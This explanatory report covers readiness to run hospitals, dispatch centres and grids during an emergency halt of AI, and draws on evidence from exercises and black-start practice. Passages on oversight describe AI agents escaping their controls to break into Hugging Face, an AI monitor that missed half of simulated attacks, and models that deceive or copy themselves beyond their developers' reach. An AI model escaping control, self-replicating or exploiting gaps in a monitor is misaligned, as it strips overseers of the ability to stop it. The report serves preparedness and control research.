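# Shutdown drills and readiness testing for operating society without AI

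## What does it mean to be ready to operate without AI?

An AI halt is a deliberate emergency stop of AI systems across a sector, a country or the world, which authorities would order only as a last resort. It differs from an outage, which nobody chooses, and from a ban on building more powerful systems, which leaves existing ones running. A halt would stop AI tools that people already use, such as an assistant that drafts a doctor's notes or a program that answers a bank's customers at night.

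No country appears to have held a drill for an AI shutdown. But grid operators rehearse restarting after a total blackout, and banks rehearse losing their data centres, so most of what we can say about rehearsing an AI shutdown has to come from fields like these.

A society that wants the option of halting AI needs two separate abilities. Stopping capacity is the ability to switch AI systems off and keep them off. Continuity capacity is the ability of hospitals, utilities, banks, government and firms to keep essential services going during a halt. It depends on fallbacks, which are the manual procedures (such as paper charts), older software or spare equipment that replace an AI system. A second AI model from another supplier may be good enough in an ordinary outage, but a halt would shut it down too.

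### One capacity without the other

The clearest case of stopping capacity in use came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

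Suppose a hospital had relied on Fable 5 to write its discharge letters, discarded its old templates and laid off the clerks. The provider could still have shut the model off, and patients would have waited for their letters. In June the hospital could have switched to another Anthropic model, since the others stayed available, but an AI halt would remove those too.

A society could also be ready to do without AI but unable to turn it off. A hospital whose nurses chart on paper for one shift a month could do without AI tomorrow, even if copies of a dangerous model were running on thousands of private computers across the country and nobody could stop them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building AI smarter than humans, consider shutdown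 fairly straightforward while a system sits in data centres. They doubt that it is feasible at all once the system has spread to personal computers. For such systems, they suggest research into measures such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid, or weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. Either would also knock out most of the equipment that a hospital's fallback depends on.

An organisation that is poorly prepared to work without AI is also less able to switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallbacks, people who have kept the old skills and a tested transition procedure would all make stopping easier. This is a conceptual argument, and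 they offer no measurements. The June episode gives it some support. Two days after the order, more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Dependence was only part of their complaint, since they also thought that the models posed no risk that could justify the order.

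### Plans, capacities and demonstrations

A plan describes who would do what. The capacity to carry it out exists when the necessary people, equipment and authority are in place. Demonstrating that capacity requires observing it work under conditions close to the real ones.

OpenAI's emergency shutdown procedures illustrate the difference between a plan and a capacity. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems is still a plan, but OpenAI already has the capacity to respond to alarms. A monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that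 the alarm was false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but this is weaker evidence than a live trial because the company was judging a case it already knew.

Anthropic directly tested one component, its monitoring, by running 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitor caught only 8 in all ten. Before that test, an outsider could have said only that Anthropic had a monitor. The test measured only detection, not how quickly anyone could stop an attack after noticing it.

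Drills, exercises and tests are different, although the words overlap in ordinary speech. In a drill, staff practise one procedure, such as switching a ward to paper charts, until they can do it reliably. An exercise takes several people or organisations through a scenario to train them and find gaps. It can be anything from a discussion around a table to switching off a real system. A test has a pass mark set in advance. The ward's drill would become a test if the hospital decided beforehand that any late medicine meant failure.

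### Why anyone wants the option

The usual reason for wanting a halt option is loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines this as situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Researchers have already seen warning signs in advanced models, including deception and the ability to copy themselves without help. Containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so responders need to act quickly. Yet Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers set their escalation procedures in advance and train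 on them regularly.

MIRI's researchers expect that AI far beyond human ability would probably lead to human extinction if development continues on its present course. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) therefore proposes an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. The paper calls the stop itself the Halt and divides it into three stages. Acute risk mitigation deals with an emergency in progress, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's computers. A short-term pause would provide months to years of extra time, and a long-term moratorium would last until researchers could justify going on. The Off Switch might have several levels, so that a government could stop one kind of activity and allow others.

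Many experts put the chance of extinction far lower than MIRI does, and Barnett and Scher know that most of the world does not share their conclusion. Their main request is therefore modest. They ask governments to preserve the option to halt, which would also help against terrorism or a destabilising arms race. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely could accept that much if the option were cheap and safe, but its safety is open to dispute. Barnett and Scher ask how to keep the machinery away from people trying to seize power illegitimately, and how to weigh the harm of false alarms against the harm of acting too late. After the June order, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, raised the more practical objection in Bloomberg Government's report that a blunt restriction can slow the repair of security flaws and push users towards workarounds that are harder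 to see.

MIRI's proposals also differ in what they would switch off. Barnett and colleagues distinguish the ability to restrict training (building a model) from the ability to restrict inference (running a finished one). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, that mostly restricts training. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Current applications would stay available, so a doctor's note-taking assistant would keep working and its users would need little continuity capacity. An AI halt in the sense used here stops inference. It corresponds most closely to MIRI's acute stage, when the danger comes from systems already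 running and there may be no time to sort the harmless ones from the rest.

### What would stop, and what would slow down

Surveys of American health care give the most detailed picture of how much an essential service relied on AI by 2026. The US health department's technology policy office (ASTP, 2025) reported that 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI includes machine learning and other models that make forecasts from patient data. It is older than chatbots, and anyone who orders a halt to AI would have to say whether the order covers it. Generative AI, which writes text, was less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reported that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals surveyed had built it into their records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned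 to do so within a year.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 72% of physicians had brought at least one AI tool into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% includes another 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) covers a market-research survey in which 75% of 120 US health systems had at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% a year before.

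Adoption is a poor guide to dependence, however. HIT Consultant (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas and just 2% ran it across the whole enterprise. Dependence is affected even more by what the tools do. In the AMA survey, the most common uses were summarizing medical research (39%), drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), and documenting billing codes and visits (28%), while 17% used AI for assistive diagnosis. In a halt, most of this work would slow down rather than stop, because doctors could do it by hand as long as they remembered how and the hospital had enough of them.

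A service is more likely to stop completely when software passes work straight to a model and no person or older program is ready to take over. Banks and public offices may be moving toward this arrangement. Anthropic has announced that the technology firm DXC will integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on, and that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will build Claude-based products for clients in finance, health care and the public sector. These are plans, and they don't show how much of a bank would stop without AI. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a warning that the June cut-off could have far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks in Europe and Britain. That warning is also a forecast, but it points to a reason for building continuity capacity that has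 nothing to do with rogue AI: a foreign government may decide to cut off a country's AI.

Outages on 3 September 2026 briefly tested how software development and automated customer service operate without AI. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. The coding tools Codex and Claude Code were also affected. Applications that rely on one supplier can switch to another only if engineers have built that option in advance, and that morning a firm that used ChatGPT as its fallback for Claude had no working fallback. No company has confirmed a common cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error, while Grok's operator reported a failure at its Memphis computing centre. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up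 call* noted that Anthropic rents computing capacity from the same group, and that some users suspected that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT.

The effects were mild. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor, remarked that the world had, surprisingly, not stopped. But the disturbance lasted less than four hours, and most office work can wait that long. A halt might last for weeks. Postponed work would then pile up, and a service that had at first only slowed could stop. Ticong suggests that firms test their readiness on a small scale by removing the main model from a workflow for a while and checking whether employees can finish the same task without requesting new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for an engineer. Many companies list a second supplier but have never run this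 test.

### Two open questions

Rehearsing a halt to AI may cause the harm that the rehearsal is meant to limit. Talking through a halt in a meeting room endangers nobody, but it won't show whether the paper forms are out of date or whether the night shift has ever seen them. Switching off a hospital's AI for a day would show both, but it could harm a patient.

The other question is whether the capacity to operate without AI decays if nobody tests it. If it does, it would be risky for a country to write its fallback procedures once, store the equipment and leave both alone until an emergency, because a halt option that looks sound on paper may disappear unnoticed before the government needs it. Many doctors have a similar concern about their own profession. In the AMA survey, 70% were somewhat or very concerned that AI would cause current students and residents to lose skills, though only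 28% were as concerned about themselves.

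## What can each kind of exercise show?

A hospital or ministry can test whether it could still work without AI through four kinds of exercise, which differ mainly in how much is real. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario and touch no system. In a simulated exercise, they do their real tasks, but respond to invented events or use an imitation of the system. In a partial-live exercise, managers switch off some real systems or run them on their fallback, within set limits of place, time or function. In a full-live exercise, managers switch off the real system at full scale, and its users have to work without it.

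| | Tabletop | Simulated | Partial-live | Full-live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is real | The participants, their plans and their disagreements | The staff, their tasks and usually the clock | Some of the users, equipment and consequences | Everything inside the organisation |
| What is pretended | The emergency and every action | The emergency, and usually the patients or customers | The scale, since most of the service still has its AI | The reason for the stop; staff also know when it will end |
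| Faults it can reveal | Unclear authority, plans that contradict each other | Missing skills, slow procedures, poor communication | Hidden links between systems, outdated data, broken equipment | Overload, fatigue, trouble restarting |
| Faults it will miss | Whether people can do what they say they would do | Faults in real equipment that nobody uses that day | Problems that appear only at full scale | Problems that appear only when other organisations lose AI too |
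| Cost | A room, a facilitator and a day of people's time | Often months of planning, and staff taken off other work | Extra staff on duty, and engineers to contain the outage | The same for the whole organisation, plus lost service |
| What it can break | Nothing directly | Little, beyond the work that staff leave undone | Service for the people inside the limits | Service for everyone |

### How official guidance sorts exercises

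The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the US government's common method for planning and evaluating exercises, separates exercises in which people talk from those in which they act. Seminars, workshops, tabletops and games are discussion-based. A seminar introduces a plan, a workshop usually writes one, and in a game teams make decisions under set rules and see the consequences.

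There are three types of operations-based exercise, and the drill is the simplest. A functional exercise puts managers under realistic pressure in real time, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. A full-scale exercise usually involves several agencies, which actually move their people and equipment. The guidance recommends working up from simple exercises to complex ones over several years.

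A "full-scale" exercise can still be a simulation in which nobody switches anything off. For example, fire engines may drive to a site full of actors with painted wounds while every hospital computer in the city works normally. None of the seven definitions requires an organisation to do without a system that people are relying on.

US federal guidance on contingency plans for computer systems distinguishes exercises from tests. An exercise is a simulation that leaves the working system alone, whether participants discuss their duties or perform them in an imitation environment. A test checks the equipment itself in conditions as close to normal operation as possible, for example by cutting the power to a server. Tests can cover one component, a whole system, or everything that a contingency plan depends on. A partial-live exercise roughly matches a component or system test, and a full-live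 exercise matches a test of everything. The match is imperfect because engineers who doubt that a test will succeed may run it on a copy of the system. A rehearsal for an AI halt needs both exercises and tests, since most fallbacks combine people and older machines.

### One dispatch centre at four levels

In a hypothetical emergency dispatch centre, an AI system listens to each call, ranks its urgency and proposes which ambulance to send. Without it, staff would use printed question cards and an older scheduling program. Before any exercise, the managers know only that the fallback plan mentions both.

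The managers begin with a tabletop exercise and invite the ambulance service, the AI supplier and the regional health authority. The facilitator announces that the government has ordered a halt at 7 pm on a Saturday. The shift supervisor assumes that the director will switch the system off. The director assumes that the supplier will do it remotely, but the supplier's representative says the company acts only on written instructions from the customer. By lunchtime the managers have learned that nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop the system, and that they can't tell whether the order covers the software that transcribes calls. Someone mentions that the question cards are in the cupboard by the door, and the discussion moves on.

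The next step is a simulated exercise in the training room, where eight call-takers use the cards while actors telephone them. Suppose that a call takes four minutes with AI and nine minutes with the cards. Eight people could handle 120 calls an hour with AI but only about 53 without it. If a busy Saturday brings 60 calls an hour, the queue grows by about seven calls every hour. The managers learn that they need at least nine call-takers to keep pace, and more if they want any slack. They also learn that nobody hired in the past two years had used the cards before. But the actors spoke clearly and knew their addresses, and the cards were newly printed, so the exercise doesn't show how staff would cope with confused callers or old cards.

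For a partial-live exercise, the managers take the AI away from one row of desks for two hours on a quiet Tuesday morning. The AI keeps ranking those calls in the background, so that a supervisor can step in if a call-taker badly underrates one. Real callers panic, speak other languages or don't know where they are. The old scheduling program has no record of streets built since the centre stopped updating it. Worse, the screens in the ambulances reject any job without a code that only the AI produces. The managers now know that their fallback can't work without the AI. They still don't know how a Saturday night would go, because the other desks took the calls that this row was too slow to answer.

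Some things can be learned only from a full-live exercise, in which an emergency call centre turns off its AI for a weekend. The centre would see how many mistakes call-takers make in the tenth hour, whether off-duty staff come in when called, and how long it takes to enter two days of paper records afterwards. It would also find out whether the supplier can really switch the system off and keep it off. The danger is that some callers stuck in the queue may be having heart attacks. The weekend would still be easier than a real halt, because neighbouring centres would have their AI and could take some of the calls, and everyone would know that the exercise ended on Monday.

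Working up to the weekend test therefore protects the public as well as teaching the staff. A centre that went straight to that test would discover the ambulance code problem while every caller in the city was depending on the centre.

### Do exercises improve real performance?

Health services have studied emergency exercises more than most fields have, but the evidence is still thin. The United States has spent more than $20 billion on health security since 2002, but *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that there is little systematic data for comparing what worked. Large emergencies are rare, so researchers can seldom observe how people respond to one soon after practising.

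On 22 March 2017, 108 health workers in Manchester, mainly commanders, attended Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise about a mass-casualty attack. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff distributed and treated 187 imaginary casualties in real time. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and the health service used the casualty plan that both exercises had tested.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 people who had responded to that year's attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise rated how well their training had prepared them at 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 for the 50 who had not. But the two groups rated their own performance almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94, and did not differ significantly on command or communication. Of the 28 people who had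 attended the Socrates exercise, 24 said it had helped them respond, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa.

That gap favours practical exercises over discussion, but it comes from self-reports by a handful of volunteers, some of whom had attended both events. The lack of difference in performance is also hard to interpret, because staff who had missed the exercises worked beside colleagues who had attended. Some said that this helped them, which would narrow any gap between the groups. In an interview, one clinician said that the exercise had taught them to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries, and that this changed their decisions on the night. The response came within two months of the exercises, and one participant doubted that it would have gone as well after six.

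Reviews of the wider literature find few studies of this kind. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) screened 5,488 articles and found 20 studies of full-scale exercises, all observational. Fifteen measured what people or organisations had learned, and seven recorded how participants felt about the exercise. Only one followed responders into a real incident, a school shooting in Colorado six months later. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) found 22 studies, none of them randomised trials. Nineteen covered live exercises and two covered tabletops. This imbalance probably reflects what journals choose to publish, since a survey in four countries found that hospitals hold far more tabletops than live exercises.

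The research on tabletop exercises is weak. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, most of them on tabletops. Ten described a single exercise, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the review's quality criteria. Newer work is also weak. *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments* reports an average gain in competence of 34.8 percentage points after a full-scale field exercise, but the figure comes from 17 people rating themselves.

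*Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013) compared hospitals during a statewide tabletop exercise about hazardous materials, using objective measures instead of self-assessment. Hospitals that had held at least three exercises in the previous three years scored significantly higher, while the number of recent training courses made no difference. But well-run hospitals may hold more exercises, which could explain their higher scores, and the study measured performance only in a tabletop, not in a real disaster.

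A larger survey shows what an exercise may teach people who don't take part. In November 2023, Heidelberg University Hospital simulated an explosion with 100 casualties, using about 140 staff. *Impact of a full-scale mass casualty exercise on hospital staff*, by von der Forst, Germann and colleagues, analysed 669 questionnaires from before and after the exercise. Among staff who had never been in an exercise, average familiarity with the emergency plan rose from 0.36 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their knowledge of practical tasks, such as where to find materials, stayed about the same, while people who had taken part in 2023 scored at least 0.79 on these tasks. The survey can't prove that the exercise caused the difference, and the scores are again self-reported. Still, it is plausible that staff who miss an exercise hear about the plan from colleagues without learning how to carry it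 out.

Simpler exercises can also be useful. Full-scale hospital exercises can cost between €10,000 and €100,000, according to von der Forst and colleagues. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, a review by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, compared these and other live exercises with a cheaper Swedish-style format that uses whiteboards to represent hospital departments and symbols to represent patients. Across 36 studies, both approaches exposed similar gaps in plans and resources. Only six of the studies covered the cheaper format, and the reviewers did not grade their quality, but Exercise Socrates, which many Manchester staff found useful, used the same method. This suggests that the dispatch centre could run the simulated level with just actors and a spare room.

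These studies examined the arrival of extra patients, and none took away a tool that staff use every day. An AI halt would leave the number of patients the same but make each one slower to treat, so it is unknown how far the results apply.

### Three warnings that came in time

Some exercises identify the right problem but lead to too little change. In July 2004, federal and Louisiana officials spent several days in Baton Rouge working through Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans and drove more than a million people from their homes. They used the exercise to draft plans for rescue, shelter and medical care. A lack of money delayed follow-up work, and the plan was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. Thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome and the convention centre for buses to take them out.

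In Britain's Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, about 950 people from government, the health service and local agencies simulated managing an influenza pandemic at its peak. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic, and it raised doubts about whether social care could take in the patients hospitals needed to discharge. Preparations for a possible no-deal Brexit then took staff away from pandemic planning, and by June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight of the report's 22 lessons. That spring, English hospitals had discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many of them without a COVID-19 test. Because the scenario was built around influenza, officials had little reason to rehearse mass testing or a lockdown.

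The US health department's Crimson Contagion exercise ran from January to August 2019 and simulated the arrival of a new influenza virus from China. It ended with a four-day functional exercise involving 19 federal agencies and 12 states. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and they found that the country could not make enough protective equipment and medicines domestically. The first confirmed American case of COVID-19 came five months later. Officials had far less time than their counterparts in Louisiana or Britain, and too little to build new factories. They could have settled who was in charge, but in March 2020 the White House was still moving leadership of the response from the health department to the emergency management agency.

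More realism would have added little in any of these cases, because cheap exercises had already found the faults and the follow-up work failed. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* argues that a tabletop is effective only if somebody implements its recommendations. In the review by Ledbury and colleagues, 9 of the 22 papers listed no action to improve the response. The reviewers suspect that the exercise itself becomes the goal because it takes so much effort to prepare.

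### Do tabletops give false confidence?

DomPrep, an American emergency-preparedness publication, rightly points out that participants in tabletop exercises describe what they would do without demonstrating it, and that there is no industry standard for judging whether the discussion worked. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that participants themselves rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps.

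The usual way of evaluating exercises can hide false confidence. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) found questionnaires among the most common methods of evaluation. If participants leave a tabletop feeling more confident, a questionnaire will record that as a benefit whether or not the confidence is justified. To measure false confidence, researchers would have to ask people how ready they felt after a tabletop and then watch them carry out the same plan. Many studies do the first but few do the second, so the extent of false confidence is unknown.

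Some faults are only misunderstandings between people, and a discussion is enough to find them. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* lists unclear leadership among the problems that exercises commonly expose. If two officials each believe that the other decides, a facilitator can discover this in a morning. A full live exercise would reveal it too, but while callers were waiting. Authority is likely to be especially unclear in an AI halt, because the government, the supplier and the user may each control part of the shutdown mechanism. Anthropic carried out the June order within hours, so there may also be no time to resolve the confusion on the day.

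A tabletop exercise is good evidence about who makes decisions, but it doesn't show whether anything works. Its organisers can guard against false confidence by listing every claim that participants made but nobody checked, then testing each one in a drill. At the dispatch centre, the first drill would be to open the cupboard and count the cards. Ledbury and colleagues warn that even a live exercise can leave claims untested if people only pretend to fetch a key, because they may not know where it is when they need it.

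## How do power grids rehearse a restart from total blackout?

If a whole power grid goes dead, its operators must restart it from nothing, a process called a black start. A full rehearsal would mean cutting off everyone's electricity, so operators test some steps on real equipment and simulate the rest. Emergencies in Texas in February 2021 and in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 give some idea of how good that preparation is.

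### Why nobody can simply switch a dead grid back on

According to FERC, the US energy regulator, most large power stations need electricity before they can produce any. A gas-fired station, for example, normally draws power from the grid to run the pumps, fans and control systems it needs to start. Most solar and wind farms can't restart a dead grid either, because their electronics have to synchronize with the voltage and frequency of a live one. Newer equipment can set the voltage and frequency itself, but FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) found no wind or solar farms among the units that Texas relied on for a restart.

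Operators also have to match production to consumption constantly. They monitor the balance through the frequency, the number of cycles the current completes each second, which is normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers use more than the stations produce, the frequency falls, and if it falls too far, protective switches disconnect the generators. Small mismatches affect a restarting grid more because it may have only one heavy spinning machine to smooth them out with its momentum, while a healthy grid has hundreds spinning together.

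### A black start, step by step

A black start begins at stations that can start without power from the grid. Many are hydroelectric, because opening a water gate takes little power, which a battery or diesel generator can supply. Engineers then isolate a corridor of power lines, called a cranking path, and energise it as far as a larger station. The larger station uses this supply to run its pumps and fans until it can generate its own power. Energising the corridor is risky because almost all lines carry little power early in a restart, which pushes the voltage up.

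Operators next reconnect customers in small blocks, because adding too much demand at once can pull the frequency too low. When demand jumps by P megawatts, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of f × P ÷ 2E hertz per second, where f is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in megajoules. Suppose a single 100-megawatt hydro station stores 300 megajoules and needs two seconds to increase its output. If the operators add 5 megawatts of customers, the frequency drops from 50 to about 49.2 hertz, which is tolerable. If they add 30 megawatts, it drops to about 45 hertz, far below 47.5 hertz, the lowest frequency at which Spanish generators must stay connected. With ten such stations running together, the same 30 megawatts would lower the frequency by only half a hertz.

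Engineers call each isolated live area an island. In each island, one station has to keep the frequency steady by adjusting its output as demand changes, while the other stations share the load. Few stations control frequency this way in normal operation. One Texas transmission company told FERC's team that nobody had a verified list of stations able to do it, and that it had had trouble with stations unfamiliar with the task. In October 2023, Texas approved a rule requiring station owners to declare whether their stations can do it.

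The last step is to join the islands. Operators wait until two neighbouring islands have almost the same frequency and voltage and their currents rise and fall together, then close the switch between them. If they close it too early, a surge can knock out both islands. A bigger island can reconnect bigger blocks of customers at a time, so the work speeds up.

### What operators test, and how often

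The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules that grid companies follow in the United States and much of Canada. NERC's *EOP-005-3* requires each transmission operator, the company that runs the high-voltage lines, to confirm at least once every five years that its restoration plan would work. It can do this by analysing a real event, running computer simulations or carrying out tests.

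Each black-start unit must also pass a live test at least once every three calendar years. Staff start the unit without grid support and use it to energise a dead bus, a section of a substation that has no voltage. *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (2023), the version that Alberta's grid operator, AESO, uses, sets the same interval. Choosing such an interval is a mathematical problem that applies to any standby equipment.

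Control-room operators must receive restoration training every year. Field crews with unusual restoration duties, and the staff who start the black-start units, must get at least two hours every two years. A companion standard, EOP-006, requires each reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid companies across a wide region, to hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year. The coordinator must invite every company in its plan at least once every two years. Many operators train on simulators that reproduce their control room, but the wording would also allow a tabletop exercise.

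| Step | How North American operators check it |
|---|---|
| A black-start unit starts alone and energises a dead bus | Live test at least every three years |
| The unit energises a line and starts a larger station | Usually simulation, with some voluntary live tests |
| Operators add customers in blocks and join islands | Simulation and operator drills |
| Fuel keeps arriving throughout | Often an assumption in the simulation |

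Great Britain's Electricity System Restoration Standard, which the government introduced in 2021, sets deadlines for restoring power. By 31 December 2026 the system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all of the country's demand within five days. The North American standards specify how often to test but set no such deadlines. British planners can work backwards from theirs to the number of units and crews they need. But only a real blackout would show whether Britain can meet the deadlines, so the evidence has to come mostly from models.

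### Why the whole procedure stays in the simulator

In a full live exercise, operators would black out a region and then restore it. Hospitals would run on backup generators, trains would stop, and people who depend on medical equipment at home would be in danger. The operators also couldn't call off the exercise if something went wrong, because only the procedure they were testing could end the blackout.

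A simulation is a reasonable substitute because engineers know the physics of generators and lines well, but it can be wrong about a particular machine, so live tests still help. FERC's team recommends that operators voluntarily go beyond the required test where feasible, by energising a real line and starting the next station, and then use the results to correct their computer models. Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources* describes an earlier study by the same regulators, from 2018, in which tests under realistic conditions led utilities to revise their restoration plans, models and drills.

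### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, it was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. Rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more of them. The automatic defences, designed to stop a falling frequency, cut off blocks of customers. The Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) concluded that this may have pushed the voltage higher.

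The restart followed a written plan that divided Spain into seven zones. The times below are Spanish.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | Power from France reaches the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | The first Spanish customers reconnect, using 31 megawatts |
| 14:34 | The Moroccan supply drops out, and the southern island later has to start again |
| 14:46 | All nuclear plants confirm an outside supply for their own equipment |
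| 15:14 | The first large thermal unit joins |
| 17:49 | Operators begin to join the islands |
| 18:36 | Spain sends power to Portugal |
| 22:30 | About half of Spanish demand is back |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully back |
| 04:00 | All of Spain's transmission substations are live |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

Most of the people affected had electricity again within a day. Spain would have easily met Britain's targets, but it had some advantages. The blackout came on a spring day, when demand was low, and all three of the main Spanish islands began with power from abroad, two from France and one from Morocco. Only the smaller islands in the north and west grew from hydro stations that had started without outside power.

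According to the Spanish government's report, several black-start plants, which are required to start without outside power, couldn't do so stably and connected only after receiving voltage from another island. This slowed building the first basic network of live lines. Power Peak Digest also reports failed first attempts at a black start and lines that tripped repeatedly.

When the 2025 Iberian blackout began, Portugal had contracts with only two black-start stations. The hydroelectric plant at Castelo de Bode started at 16:11 Spanish time, more than three and a half hours into the blackout, and the gas-fired plant at Tapada do Outeiro started at 17:26, according to Wikipedia's article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Operators then reconnected customers in steps of about 5 megawatts, and later 10 and 30. Going too fast can cause further collapses, and some did occur, according to *The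 Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout* (2025) by INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute. REN, the Portuguese grid operator, planned to supply hospitals, security forces, airports and transport first.

A weakness in the tests probably explains why some plants failed to run stably. The North American test only requires a unit to start and energise a dead bus, and a unit that can do this may still fail to hold the frequency while customers reconnect. This explanation is uncertain because Spanish tests may differ and the government's report doesn't explain each failure. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) includes black-start capability and testing among its recommendations. The trade publication Digital Substation calls for compulsory tests every three years and after any significant change to a unit's voltage regulator or protection system. A 2017 EU regulation already requires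 a test every three years, so testing after changes would add more, since new settings may stop a unit that passed its last test from working.

Other delays came from equipment that generator tests don't cover. Several distribution companies couldn't operate some substations remotely even after the voltage had returned, so crews had to drive there and switch them by hand. Telephone and data links failed between control centres and those crews, and in some cases between the national operator and the distribution companies. Restoration took longer in areas with many scattered substations. The work got done because there were still people who could operate a substation by hand, and a company that had cut those jobs would have had to wait.

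### Texas, February 2021

Texas came close to a total blackout in February 2021. A winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment, and the grid operator, ERCOT, cut off customers to keep the frequency up. ERCOT later said the grid had been less than five minutes from collapse. All 28 of its black-start units used natural gas as their main fuel. During the storm, 82% of them, or about 23, had an outage or some other loss of capability, according to the article *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*. The units didn't all fail at the same moment, so a restart might still have been possible, but a collapse could have left Texas without power for weeks.

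This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent systems at once. The cold that nearly brought down the grid also damaged the means of restarting it. Testing each unit every three years would probably not have revealed the problem, because a unit that starts on a mild day with gas in the pipe may fail in a storm that has cut off the gas.

FERC's 2023 study looked at nine Texas electricity and gas companies. ERCOT had confirmed by simulation that it had enough black-start units, but the simulation assumed that gas would keep flowing throughout a blackout. That is doubtful because much of the gas system needs electricity. Gas companies had no say in which power stations ERCOT chose for black start, and the standard restoration plan doesn't fully cover how the two industries depend on each other.

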